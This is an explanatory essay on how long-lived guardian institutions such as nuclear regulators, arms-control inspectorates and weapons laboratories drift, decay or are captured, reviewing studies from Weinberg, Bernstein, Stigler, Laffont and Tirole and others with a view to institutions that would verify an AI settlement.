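# Mission drift and decay in long-lived institutions that guard against catastrophe

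## What guardian institutions are and how they can fail

A guardian institution is a standing body whose main job is to prevent or detect a rare, very large harm. Examples include nuclear safety regulators, inspectorates that check whether states comply with arms treaties, laboratories that look after nuclear weapons, and boards that maintain sea dikes. The harm may not come for decades, if at all. In that time a guardian can lose sight of its purpose, or keep its purpose but lose the skill to carry it out, and outsiders may not find out until the disaster happens.

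An ordinary agency learns quickly how well it is performing. When a postal service loses letters or a tax office sends out wrong bills, people complain within weeks. A guardian institution that does well can point only to a catastrophe that did not happen, and often it would not have happened even without the institution.

An AI settlement is a lasting arrangement among states, or among states and firms, that limits dangerous AI development. It would need guardian institutions to keep checking compliance long after the governments that signed it had left office. These institutions would also have to stay competent through long periods in which nothing visibly went wrong.

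### The missing feedback

Suppose a hazard has a 1 in 50 chance of causing an accident each year if nobody guards against it, and a competent body cuts that chance to 1 in 500. The probability of ten years without an accident is then about 98% (0.998^10) with the competent body and about 82% (0.98^10) with a body that does nothing.

A competent inspectorate and a useless one will most likely have the same clean record. A minister who starts out thinking hers is equally likely to be either should, after ten years without an accident, put the chance that it is competent at about 55%. She would need roughly 160 such years to reach 95%. A single accident would cancel the reassurance of about 125 quiet years, because an accident in any given year is ten times likelier under a useless inspectorate. Her real position is worse than this, because the calculation assumes that she knows both accident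 rates, which nobody does for a truly rare event, and that the inspectorate stays the same throughout. If its staff and habits change, quiet years from the 1980s are poor evidence about the inspectorate she has now.

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee from 1955 to 1973, faced a real version of this calculation. Weinberg (1979), in *Nuclear Energy*, wrote that he had been comfortable with the industry's record until the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania that March. Water-cooled reactors outside the communist countries had run for 500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without a meltdown, or about 1,500 including the US Navy's reactors. In 1975, a study led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the US regulator had estimated the chance of a meltdown with a sizeable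 release of radioactivity at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and perhaps 1 in 2,000 at worst. Weinberg thought the record came close to vindicating the 1 in 2,000 figure.

Then, at Three Mile Island, two closed valves disabled a back-up water supply, operators made mistakes, and the core partly melted. As far as Weinberg could tell, the Rasmussen study had not contemplated that sequence. Little radioactivity escaped, so the accident did not refute Rasmussen's number, which concerned larger releases. But Weinberg now suspected that the study had made too little allowance for human error. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research arm, estimated an even chance of such an incident in every 400 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of having no such incident in 500 reactor-years would still have been about 42%. Adding the Navy's years lowers the chance to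 about 7%, which would have been real evidence against Starr's rate, but only if a naval reactor and its crew were treated as interchangeable with a utility's plant.

How fast a guardian can learn depends on how many things it watches. Weinberg calculated that if the chance of a serious accident is 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, 100 reactors would produce one about every 200 years, and 10,000 reactors one every two years. He was worried about public confidence, but the same arithmetic determines how quickly a regulator gets evidence. A regulator with a huge fleet learns sooner, but only because serious accidents happen more often. Nuclear war is the extreme case, since there is only one world to watch and one failure may be too many. In *The Bell and The Bomb*, an essay posted on the blog Nuclear Green in 2008, Weinberg called the non-use of nuclear weapons the most important event of the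 fifty years after Hiroshima, and also a "non-event".

The politicians who fund a guardian are no better placed than its staff to learn from rare events. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) presents a formal model of how political actors learn when their data consist of rare events and sudden jumps, and when their options, such as closing a programme, are costly and hard to reverse. The paper applies the model to the closing of government agencies, but politicians who set a flood board's yearly budget face the same difficulty.

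Continued success can also reduce vigilance. The economist Allen Kneese warned that this can happen even in technically advanced countries, in a statement to the US Atomic Energy Commission that the research institute Resources for the Future published as *The Faustian Bargain*. His example was the fire that killed three American astronauts in a programme that was supposedly taking the utmost precautions.

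Guardians can learn from near misses and ordinary mistakes, which are far more common than disasters, but only if people admit them. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama disabled much of the emergency cooling system. Enough of it survived to prevent a meltdown, and engineers learned from the fire. In the late 1990s the political scientist Todd La Porte spent about a year, on and off, studying the plutonium facility at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, and interviewed more than 110 people in and around it. In *Institutional Strain and Precarious Values in Meeting Future Nuclear Challenges*, La Porte (1998) rated from 1 to 5 how evident various traits of highly reliable organizations were in the division that ran the facility. Sense of mission got a 5, technical competence a 4, and rewards for finding and reporting errors a 2. He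 also noted that punishment for admitting a mistake seemed predictable there. He described his ratings as subjective and asked readers to treat them as hypotheses. Still, they describe a plausible and worrying case of a skilled and committed organization discouraging the reports it most needs.

Good reporting covers only the problems that people recognize. Goble, Bier and Renn, in *Two types of vigilance are essential to effective hazard management*, distinguish watching for known warning signs from noticing surprises, such as confusing signals and responsibilities that nobody has acknowledged. Watching for known signs requires focus and a firm framework of knowledge, while noticing surprises requires looser attention and a readiness to question that framework. They argue that the two habits can therefore conflict within one organization. The valves at Three Mile Island fit their account,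 because a regulator could have checked every item on Rasmussen's list and missed them.

### Four groups of guardians

**The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)** licenses and inspects civilian reactors in the United States. Congress created its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, in 1946 to develop both nuclear weapons and peaceful uses of atomic energy, and from 1954 that commission also licensed private utilities' reactors. In 1974 Congress split it up, giving its regulatory work to the NRC and its research to a separate agency, which the Department of Energy absorbed in 1977. A five-seat commission heads the NRC. The agency oversees more than 90 operating reactors, so it sees many small incidents but hardly any large ones.

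**The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)**, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and runs safeguards, the inspections and accounting it uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Its inspectors can detect a diversion but have no power to stop one; the agency's board of governors can report a state to the UN Security Council. An inspectorate may be useful simply because a state cannot easily get rid of it unnoticed. Weinberg (1978) argued in *Outline for An Acceptable Nuclear Future* that inspectors should live at nuclear sites, because a government that wanted to take weapons material from its power plants would almost surely have to expel them first, which would give the plan away.

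**The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)**, in The Hague, has verified compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. For its first quarter-century it could measure its progress, because its inspectors watched states destroy more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last declared stocks in July 2023. The OPCW still inspects chemical plants and investigates alleged attacks, but more of its work now consists of watching for any return to chemical weapons, and there will usually be nothing to find.

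**The US nuclear weapons laboratories** are Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design warheads, and Sandia, which engineers most of the non-nuclear parts. Contractors run all three for the National Nuclear Security Administration, a semi-autonomous agency that Congress created within the Department of Energy in 1999. The laboratories are guardians in a looser sense than the other three bodies because they must both prevent accidental detonations and make sure the warheads would work, so that they deter attack. Since the United States stopped nuclear explosive testing in 1992, the laboratories have assessed the stockpile by inspection, experiment and computer simulation.

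### Drift, decay, lapse and abolition

Mission drift is a gradual change in what an institution actually pursues, away from its original purpose. A regulator has drifted if its officials, however skilled as engineers, come to care mainly about keeping plants running. Decay is loss of the ability to do the job, whether or not the purpose has changed. For example, a laboratory decays when its last plutonium specialists retire without successors, even if the remaining staff still believe in the work.

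Drift and decay can threaten the same institution at once. In the late 1990s, Los Alamos, a research laboratory, was taking on the production job of re-manufacturing up to 50 plutonium warhead cores a year. La Porte observed that research and production usually have quite different cultures, and that when one organization houses both, the values of one may come to predominate strongly, which would be drift. He also found too few radiation control technicians in some of the laboratory's rooms and few staff in materials science. He warned that this thin coverage could turn into important gaps as production grew, which would be decay.

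A lapse is a period in which a guardian still exists but could not detect or stop the harm it guards against. Drift or decay can cause one, and so can a sudden event, such as a state's refusal to admit inspectors. Most lapses cause no harm at the time. If the risk of an accident without a working guardian is 1 in 50 a year, a guardian could be useless for five years and still have about a 90% chance of seeing no accident in that time. Nobody would notice the lapse, whether or not it had ended, and historians would have no disaster to prompt them to look for it. Accident counts are therefore a poor measure of how often lapses occur.

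Abolition is much easier to see, and it is more common than the popular belief that bureaucracies never die suggests. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) followed US government agencies from 1946 to 1997 and found that 62% of those created in that period had ended. Political turnover was one of the main causes, and agencies were at greater risk when their opponents gained power. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if its name and functions both changed, and a stricter definition would give a lower rate. The figure also covers agencies of every kind, so it doesn't show how guardian institutions in particular fare.

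A guardian institution can be abolished without the loss of the protection it gave. The Atomic Energy Commission was abolished, but its safety work continued under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An institution can also keep its name, building and budget while neglecting its protective work for many years. For someone living near a reactor, this is worse than abolition, because people can at least see when a regulator is gone.

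### Weinberg's bargain and institutional constancy

In a 1972 *Science* article, "Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy", Weinberg argued that nuclear power requires unusually durable social institutions. He called this a Faustian bargain. Society gets an inexhaustible source of energy and in return, in Kneese's summary, must maintain great vigilance and the highest quality control, continuously and indefinitely. Weinberg returned to the phrase in 1979 and spoke of "an unprecedented degree of expertise, attention to detail", and of social stability.

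A large reactor holds about 15 billion curies of radioactivity, which only time can reduce. The decay of this material produces some 200,000 kilowatts of heat while the reactor runs. A week after shutdown it still produces 8,500 kilowatts, so the fuel will melt if cooling stops too soon. Nobody can therefore switch off a nuclear plant and walk away. But the companies that own plants can go bankrupt, and an accident might bankrupt them. Weinberg compared the problem with abandoned strip mines, which go on leaking acid when there is no longer anyone to hold responsible. With reactors, he pointed out, we know in advance that somebody will have to stay. He concluded that whoever operates them must be likely to survive for as long as they contain appreciable radioactivity, and that government, as the longest-lived institution we have, must take on the long surveillance of waste.

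Weinberg also doubted that small operators could keep up the strength and memory that the work requires. Of the 41 American utilities with nuclear plants in 1979, 27 had only one reactor. He thought staff on a large site would remember a mishap at one unit when they ran the next. He also worried about boredom, since operators need to be an elite but the job is mostly dull. The remedies he offered were money, status and shorter shifts, which airline pilots and anaesthetists already had.

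Kneese accepted that fission carried this burden and doubted that any society could bear it. Estimates at the time put the period for which high-level waste must stay isolated at 200,000 years or more, and he knew of no government that had lasted more than an instant by comparison. He favoured phasing out existing reactors while research continued on other energy sources. Weinberg thought the waste would be dangerous for about 1,000 years, after which it would be no more hazardous than the uranium it came from. He considered waste a lesser problem than the running reactor.

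Weinberg and Kneese disagreed partly about how long the hazard lasts, but more about whether it needs tending. Weinberg cited the natural reactors in Gabon, where the plutonium and many of the fission products have stayed in place, unattended, for almost 2 billion years. Kneese was thinking of the surface stores then being planned, where a complete failure of cooling would soon be disastrous. A guardian's failure in the year 2500 matters little if rock can hold the waste, but a great deal if pumps must keep running. The case for a very durable guardian is therefore strongest where the danger returns as soon as people stop paying attention, and designing a facility that doesn't need that attention does more than any reform of the regulator could.

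In 1996 Todd La Porte and Ann Keller named the quality Weinberg was asking for "institutional constancy". La Porte defined it in 1998 as "faithful adherence to a mission and its operational imperatives" while the social and institutional surroundings change. He expected nuclear materials to require it for at least 50 to 100 years, perhaps for centuries, and he thought it would take both steadfast political will and an organization built for the purpose. The definition rules out both drift from the mission and decay in carrying it out, but it allows change. An institution may adapt its technology and structure if it must, as long as it does so in the spirit of the original commitment. A regulator that applied the rules of 1975 unaltered to a new type of reactor would not meet the definition.

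It is hard to judge from outside whether an institution has stayed constant to its mission, because one that is drifting will usually describe its changes as adaptation. Los Alamos had traditionally seen its mission as research and development, so its move into making plutonium cores could be called drift. But someone who thought the laboratory existed to keep the nuclear deterrent credible could see the move as consistent with its original commitment.

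## The life-cycle theory: do regulators weaken with age?

Outsiders struggle to see drift while it is happening, so it would help to know when to expect it. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the Princeton political scientist Marver Bernstein argued that American regulatory commissions pass through four stages (gestation, youth, maturity and old age) and end up serving the industries that Congress had told them to control. Political scientists use the term "capture" for regulation that serves the regulated industry against the public interest because of the industry's influence.

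### Bernstein's four stages

During gestation, a group that an industry has harmed campaigns for a law. The farmers of the Grange movement, for example, objected to railroads charging more for short hauls than for long ones, and in 1887 Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to regulate the railroads. Bernstein thought such campaigns could take twenty years or more and usually ended in a compromise, in which the campaigners got their agency but its powers were vaguely worded.

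A young commission's staff believe in the cause but have little experience, and the industry's lawyers contest each new power in court. The people who campaigned for the new law treat it as a victory and move on to other things, while the industry still has to deal with the commission all the time.

By maturity, the coalition that won the law is gone, and Congress and the president have lost interest. The officials have to work with the industry every day, so they come to prefer settled precedent to open fights, and many start to feel responsible for the industry's health. In old age these habits harden. Procedure slows decisions, cases pile up, Congress sees little reason to raise the budget, and the commission mostly protects established firms.

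Bernstein conflated two causes of decline, the loss of outside support and the accumulation of rules and habits with age. If age is the cause, every old regulator should be in poor shape. If lost support is the cause, a regulator should stay vigorous while it keeps its supporters and recover if it regains them. Weingast (1978), in *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture*, a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, complained that Bernstein's comparison with a living body left out any mechanism by which politics changes what an agency does.

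### Do older regulators do worse?

Meier and Plumlee (1978) wrote in *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity* that Bernstein's theory dominated discussion of why regulation fails. They tested it by examining the political support, industry relations and rigidity of eight regulatory agencies over each agency's entire life. As the agencies aged, they did not necessarily lose support, and they did not become more captured or more rigid. Eight agencies are too few to rule out a mild tendency to decline, but the sequence that Bernstein said commissions generally go through should have been visible even in a small group.

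A longer record of a single agency also gives the theory little support. Zellner (1974), in *The Behavior of Regulatory Commissions*, tested several theories, including Bernstein's, on data from Virginia's State Corporation Commission between 1903 and 1973. He accepted none of them without reservation, and Bernstein's was not among the two that fitted best. Virginia's previous railroad commission, which dated from 1877, is also hard to reconcile with Bernstein's theory, because it was useless from the start and remained so for about 25 years, so age was not the cause. The legislature let it only supervise and recommend, the railroads defeated every attempt to strengthen it, and Zellner thought it could do them no harm.

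Studying a regulator in only one period doesn't show whether it declined or was weak from the beginning. Weingast made this point against economists who had shown that the ICC protected railroads from trucking competition in the 1920s and 1930s, and who concluded that Congress had created it to serve the railroads. In the ICC's first years, short-haul rates fell, which may well have helped the farmers who had campaigned for it. He found a similar pattern in work on the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines. In the late 1940s, fares in regulated markets were hardly higher than in unregulated ones, and the gap opened about a decade later. Both cases fit the first half of Bernstein's story, in which an agency serves the public first and the industry later.

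### Can a regulator keep its supporters?

Bernstein had suggested that decay begins when the constituency for regulation dies away. Sabatier (1975), in *Social movements and regulatory agencies*, asked whether that loss is inevitable. He used case studies to explore when an agency is likely to actively build a supportive constituency, and when such a constituency can monitor the agency well enough to prevent slippage after the wider public has lost interest. He called the result a "less pessimistic" theory of capture, since it makes decline depend on conditions that people can sometimes change. However, we can't learn from case studies how often those conditions hold.

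The difference between a movement and an organised constituency matters a good deal for a guardian institution, because a movement needs public excitement and a flood board that does its job will not create any. A small residents' association whose members read the dike inspection reports every year could do more for the board than thousands of people who march after a flood and have forgotten it five years later.

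### Weingast's cycle, which can reverse

Weingast's own model explains how agencies can weaken, and it predicts revival as well as decline. Legislators in the model respond to whoever rewards them at elections. Creating an agency takes a majority of the whole legislature, which a mass movement can deliver at its height. After that, a majority of the committee that oversees the agency can change what it does. The movement then fades, because voters turn to problems that still look unsolved and no single consumer has much reason to keep campaigning for a benefit that everyone will share. Producers stay involved because their trade associations often existed before the dispute began, many producers need the agency's approval for major decisions, and each firm keeps whatever it wins in its own case.

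Committee members whose districts contain many producers now gain by softening the agency's decisions. Members from consumer districts gain nothing by defending its mandate, but they can help a colleague's regulated firms in exchange for his support on another bill. So in Weingast's model, even the representatives of consumers end up helping producers. The agency in this model weakens because legislators' incentives change, not because it ages. If voters start to care about the issue again, legislators have a reason to restore the original policy. The economist David Martimort later derived a decline from a different cause, the repeated dealings between a regulator and the firm it watches.

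The model also helps explain how an agency can continue to exist after losing its purpose. A committee majority can change its policy, but only the whole legislature can abolish it.

To test the model, Weingast looked at how Congress funded agencies. American courts require agencies to base their decisions on substantial evidence. An organised industry can collect evidence for its side, but scattered consumers usually can't, so an agency that wants to rule for consumers has to do its own research. If Congress wants an agency to depend on the industry, it can give the agency little money for research. Appropriations should therefore show whom Congress wants the agency to help.

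Weingast applied this test to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Food and Drug Administration, and the Atomic Energy Commission together with its successor, the NRC. His model described their budgets better than either the life-cycle theory or the view that industries get regulators designed for their own benefit from the outset, except for the Food and Drug Administration, which none of the theories explained. The FTC is a good example of revival, since it returned to antitrust and consumer protection after years of shielding small businesses from competition. In nuclear power, two decades of policy that benefited only the industry ended when environmental groups gained influence over where and whether companies built reactors.

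Weingast called his results tentative, and some of his evidence is thin. His budgets for the Consumer Product Safety Commission cover 1974 to 1976 and those for OSHA 1972 to 1976, when both agencies were too young to have declined. The nuclear budgets run from 1972 to 1977, and the NRC replaced the Atomic Energy Commission during that period, so it is hard to separate the revival of an agency from its replacement. He concluded that the budgets ruled out the life cycle. The FTC's revival is enough to count against a theory in which decline is irreversible, but the budgets are much weaker evidence against the looser idea that regulators tend to weaken while nobody is paying attention, which his own model implies.

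### Survival and age

Researchers have better data on abolition than on drift because governments record abolition. Theories disagreed about how the risk of abolition should change with age. Anthony Downs and Theodore Lowi held that new agencies are the most vulnerable and that older ones become steadily safer as they gather allies. Theories of agency design implied that the risk rises with age, since the coalition that founds an agency protects it best at birth and later breaks up.

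Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, compared the federal agencies that existed in 1923 with those of 1973 and found that only 27 had disappeared, about 15% of the 1923 group. As Lewis pointed out, the comparison missed every agency that appeared and disappeared between those dates. It also covered only agencies within the executive departments, which may be more durable than others. Lewis reported that 62% of agencies created after 1945 had been terminated, but this is slightly too high. His counts (251 of 426) come to 59%, the figure given in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. An agency founded when one party controlled Congress and the presidency faced more than three times the baseline risk of termination when the other party controlled both.

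Carpenter and Lewis then reanalysed a trimmed version of these data, with 398 agencies and 227 terminations. Neither theory of age fitted, because the risk of abolition started low, rose for some years and then fell. They put the peak at five years in one part of the paper and at twelve in another, and their statistical models don't resolve the difference. They had controlled for changes of party, war, unemployment and the budget deficit, so age had some effect of its own. In their learning model, the risk rises at first because politicians need a few years to find out how a new agency behaves. The later fall may be partly due to selection, if the agencies with the most enemies had already been abolished.

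An old regulator is therefore fairly safe from abolition at the age when Bernstein expected it to be captured, but its survival does not show that it is working well. In Carpenter and Lewis's model, politicians close an agency after they observe failures or disobedience, so an agency protects itself best by staying out of the news. A dike inspectorate that has stopped checking dikes can go unnoticed until the next great storm. Carpenter and Lewis also counted only formal terminations. They acknowledged that budget cuts can leave an agency effectively dead while it still legally exists, but they thought such cases rare. The ICC and the Civil Aeronautics Board were arguable examples.

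In *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016) examined whether agencies that changed their missions lived longer. They followed 142 independent federal agencies from 1933 to 2011, of which 74 ended, and recorded every change in the purposes that each agency listed in the annual *United States Government Manual*. Forty-two agencies never changed their mission, and 13 changed it at least 20 times. Overall, they found no significant effect of mission change on survival.

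The timing of mission changes seemed to matter. Agencies that changed their mission in the year before new legislation affecting them had more than seven times the usual risk of termination, while those that changed it a year or two afterwards seemed safer than average. Early changes were rare, at about 1% of agency-years, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Agencies already in trouble may also have been quicker to rewrite their missions. Still, the pattern suggests that agencies survive by following the legislators of the day, whose wishes may be quite different from the founders'. Boin and colleagues relied on what agencies published about themselves, and warned that a mission statement can hide what an organization really does.

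Capture might even help an agency to survive. Carpenter and Lewis quote a 1950 book by Herbert Simon and his colleagues, who wrote that agencies draw the power to survive from their relationships with legislators, clients and other interested groups. For a regulator, the industry is often the best organised of those groups. If half of all regulators were faithful to their purpose and half were captured, and over some decades governments abolished 30% of the faithful ones and 15% of the captured ones, only about 45% of the survivors would be faithful. Nobody has measured these two rates, but if captured regulators do have better protection, we should be slightly more suspicious of a regulator that has lasted a long time. Laws that make an agency harder to abolish also protect it whether or not it still does its job.

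### How much age explains

Age by itself seems to explain little about whether a regulator stays true to its purpose. Only Bernstein's claim about the coalition has lasted from his theory. Age is a rough measure of how long ago the public last cared, because a scandal or other event can renew public interest. A regulator founded 60 years ago that has just been through a scandal may have more support, and more money for its own research, than one founded 15 years ago that the public has ignored since.

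The effects of age and of fading public interest are harder to separate in guardian institutions. A consumer agency gets a steady supply of defective products and complaints, any of which might revive interest in its work. A guardian that succeeds, or is merely lucky, gives voters no such reminder, and in Weingast's model an agency does not revive without their interest. I therefore expect the time since the last accident or scare to predict a guardian's decline better than its founding date does, though none of these studies tested that. Nearly all of the evidence comes from American agencies, most of which regulated business. Lewis left multilateral bodies and research institutions out of his data, so his survival rates do not cover the IAEA, the OPCW or the weapons laboratories, whose supporters are governments and military services rather than aggrieved voters.

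## Capture as an exchange of favours between industry and regulator

Bernstein traced the industry's influence to its daily contact with the regulator and the regulator's loss of other supporters. Economists in the 1970s instead explained it as a trade, in which industries buy favourable regulation from politicians or officials. Their theory is precise enough that one can work out who should win, by how much, and what it would take for an official to refuse.

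### Why a few firms beat many citizens

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry, as a rule, acquires its own regulation and benefits most from it. The state can use its coercive power to give an industry cash, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Stigler expected most industries to prefer the restrictions to cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then claim a share of it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not let in any new trunk airline since Congress created it in 1938.

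Industries give politicians votes and money in return for favours, and the people who lose by this seldom make a rival offer. Stigler estimated that quotas on imported oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 a person. Few people would study energy policy to save $25, and a voter who did would still have only one vote to cast on oil quotas and every other issue.

The same thing can happen with safety. Suppose a regulator proposes that 20 companies each install a back-up cooling pump costing $10 million. The pumps would cost $200 million in total and cut the expected losses of the 50 million people living nearby by $300 million. But each resident gains only $6, and reading the proposal and writing to a representative takes an evening. Each company would spend up to $10 million to stop the rule. If a successful campaign cost $4 million, it would be worthwhile for one company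 to pay for all of it, even though the other 19 would benefit for free.

Stigler looked for this pattern in the limits that American states set on truck weights in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. Limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (so trucks threatened the railroads less) and where more of the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck that served only one railroad station could carry 14,000 pounds, but one that served two or more, and so competed with the railroad, could carry only 7,000.

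Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that the pattern across states could have arisen without capture. States with long rail hauls may simply have had sparser populations, so that heavy trucks put fewer people at risk. The Texas and Louisiana rules are harder to explain this way. Carrigan and Coglianese also note that the United States deregulated airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas in the late 1970s and early 1980s, which fits poorly with the theory that industries use regulation to keep competitors out.

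Stigler focused mostly on industries that wanted more regulation. The owner of a reactor or a chemical plant will more often want less, with cheaper repairs, later deadlines and fewer inspections. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) call capture that weakens regulation "corrosive capture", and they think most of the public alarm about capture in recent decades has been about this kind. It is also the kind that should worry anyone who depends on a guardian institution.

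### Why the industry does not get everything

Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned Stigler's argument into a mathematical model and reached a milder conclusion. The politician in the model wants the largest possible net majority, M:

M = n·f − (N − n)·h

Here N is the number of voters, n is the number who benefit from a policy, f is the probability that a beneficiary supports the politician, and h is the probability that anyone else opposes him. Each extra dollar of benefit adds less to f than the last one did, while each extra dollar of loss adds more to h. A larger group of beneficiaries includes more potential supporters but leaves less for each of them, so the winners are usually a minority. The politician also stops short of giving the winners all they want, because the last concession would lose him more support than it gained.

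Suppose that waiving a share x of a safety rule gains a politician 40√x thousand votes, through the industry's money and employees, and loses him 25x² thousand votes among people who care about safety. Waiving the whole rule gains him a net 15,000 votes, but his best choice is to waive about 54% of it, for a net gain of about 22,000. If an accident makes the opposition four times as strong, his best choice falls to about 22%. If the public forgets the hazard and the opposition shrinks to a quarter of its original strength, he will waive the entire rule. These differences come only from changes in the public's attention, since the politician's character and the industry's offer stay the same.

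Peltzman also showed that a politician can gain by treating members of the same group differently, for instance by charging some consumers more to subsidise others. He therefore rejected the idea that an agency serves a single economic interest, and reported that Stigler had independently reached the same view.

Weingast (1981), in *Regulation, Reregulation, and Deregulation*, thought Peltzman's model fit single-industry agencies better than agencies such as OSHA, which regulate many industries and face scattered groups of workers or environmentalists. He also thought the model could not account for the major changes that deregulation was bringing, and objected that nobody in American government matches its vote-maximising regulator. An inspector, for example, does not stand for election, so a theory of votes cannot explain why she would bury a finding.

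### What it takes to keep an inspector honest

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) added the regulatory official to the theory of capture. Its model has a government that wants good regulation but lacks information, an agency that may find the information, and a firm that gains if the agency hides it.

Suppose a government sets an electricity company's prices to cover the cost of a plant upgrade. The upgrade costs either $30 million or $40 million, and only the company knows which. Without evidence of the true cost, the government has to allow $40 million, since otherwise a company with high costs could not do the work. A company whose real cost is $30 million then keeps the extra $10 million.

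Suppose an agency official finds documents that prove the lower figure. An important assumption of the model is that she can hide them but cannot forge them. If she reports them, prices fall and the company loses its $10 million. The company will therefore pay up to $10 million for her silence.

Bribery is wasteful, though. The company must disguise the payment, perhaps as a consultancy or a job years later, and the official may value that at much less than it costs. Call the company's gain Δ and the share of a side payment that actually reaches the official k. The most she can get for keeping quiet is k·Δ, so honest reporting pays her if her reward for it, s, satisfies

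s ≥ k·Δ

If k is 20%, the reward must be at least $2 million. This reward may still be a good bargain for the public. If officials find such documents in one upgrade out of four, the reward costs an average of $500,000 per upgrade and saves $2.5 million.

Few governments would pay an official $2 million for doing her job. Laffont and Tirole mainly conclude that a government that expects this kind of politics should instead reduce what interest groups stand to gain or lose from regulation. For example, it could let the company keep only 30 cents of each dollar by which its costs fall below $40 million. Hiding the documents would then be worth $3 million to the company, and a reward of $600,000 would be enough, but the company would also have less reason to save money. A government can also lower k, as cooling-off rules are meant to do by making officials wait before they take industry jobs.

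The stakes in safety inspection can be much larger. If a cracked pipe means a 30-day shutdown and the reactor earns its owner $1 million a day, Δ is $30 million and the inspector's reward would have to be $6 million. A reward that large would tempt inspectors to invent cracks if they could, and the model assumes that nobody can forge evidence. Letting the owner recover 80% of the cost of safety shutdowns would cut the necessary reward to $1.2 million, which is still far more than any government is likely to pay.

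Most inspectors report most cracks without a reward of this kind, so the condition must leave something out. As Carrigan and Coglianese note, officials often choose public service because they believe in an agency's mission. If c is the loss of self-respect and reputation an inspector would suffer by betraying that mission, the condition becomes s + c ≥ k·Δ. An agency whose staff stop believing in its mission must therefore offer them larger rewards to keep them honest, even if no company has changed its behaviour.

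Laffont and Tirole also found that an interest group has more power when it benefits from keeping the government badly informed. On this reasoning, a company that wants an inspector to stay silent has an advantage over residents who want her to speak up.

### What repeated dealing does

Side deals are also weak because neither party can enforce them in court. Once an official has buried a report, the company could refuse to pay. In *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies*, Martimort (1999) modelled capture as growing out of repeated dealings between an interest group and an agency. In his model, how hard it is to make side deals depends on the regulatory institutions, whereas earlier models had assumed a fixed level of difficulty.

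A simpler calculation shows the role of repetition. Suppose the company gains $10 million every year in which the official stays silent, and pays her afterwards. If it ever fails to pay, she reports everything from then on. The company will keep its promise only if its future gains are worth more than the money it would save by not paying. The most it can credibly promise is therefore $10 million multiplied by the weight it places on next year. If there is a 90% chance that the official will still be in her post next year, and the company discounts future money by 5% a year, that weight is about 0.86 and the limit is about $8.6 million. If officials change posts so often that the chance is only 10%, the limit drops below $1 million. With k at 20%, the official would gain about $1.7 million a year from silence in the first case and less than $200,000 in the second.

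Safeguards that are adequate for a new agency may therefore be too weak once its officials and the companies know each other well. On this reasoning, the danger depends on how long the same people have dealt with each other, rather than on the agency's age. The logical response is to tighten the rules over time, by raising rewards, cutting the companies' stakes or leaving officials less discretion. In Martimort's model, the long-run outcome depends on how much the government, the agency and the firm each care about the future, and on what each knows.

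### Tests on nuclear plants

Industry money can influence a regulator without any official receiving a favour. *Flexing Muscle* (Gordon and Hafer, 2005) models political spending as a warning. A company that gives heavily to politicians shows the regulator that it is willing to fight an unwelcome decision politically, which gives the regulator a reason to spend its effort elsewhere. In the model, large donors comply less than small ones, yet the regulator monitors them less.

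Gordon and Hafer tested this with data on NRC inspections of 63 privately operated nuclear plants and on the political spending of the plants' parent companies. They reported strong evidence for the pattern among large donors, and more qualified support for a further prediction, that companies cut their political spending when a plant has problems the public can see. That would make sense if a warning has little effect once everyone can see that the regulator has to act.

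Unlike most work on capture, this evidence directly concerns a guardian institution, but it has limits. Companies choose how much to donate, and those that give the most may differ in other ways that affect how inspectors treat them. Fewer inspections also do not prove that a plant became more dangerous, since the NRC could have been inspecting some plants more than necessary. Researchers also disagree about whether donations buy anything. *Power Play*, a study of American electric utilities, treats campaign contributions as implicit bribes that work through politicians' control over regulatory agencies, but acknowledges sceptics who contend that firms get no benefit from them.

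### The revolving door

Firms can reward officials with job offers, which are usually legal. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) examines how firms can use the prospect of well-paid jobs to reward lenient regulators. Unlike a bribe, this can work without any explicit deal, because an inspector only has to notice which of her former colleagues the companies hired. After the Fukushima accident, critics of Japan's nuclear industry suggested that regulators, some of whom received offers of lucrative jobs as plant operators, had let the industry influence safety and inspection rules too much, according to the Chicago Booth business school.

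The prospect of a private job can also make an official stricter, if employers want skill and she can show it only by doing her present job well. In a 2015 article, the accounting researcher Ed deHaan and three co-authors tested whether this prospect made officials stricter or more lenient at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets. They followed the careers of more than 300 of its trial lawyers. Those who later joined law firms that defend companies against the commission had generally pursued their cases more aggressively than the others. Lawyers who moved to defence firms in Washington, however, showed some signs of leniency.

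In a 2018 study of the US Patent and Trademark Office, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were also more generous to other firms that might have hired them. Other inventors cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests that the examiners had let through weaker applications.

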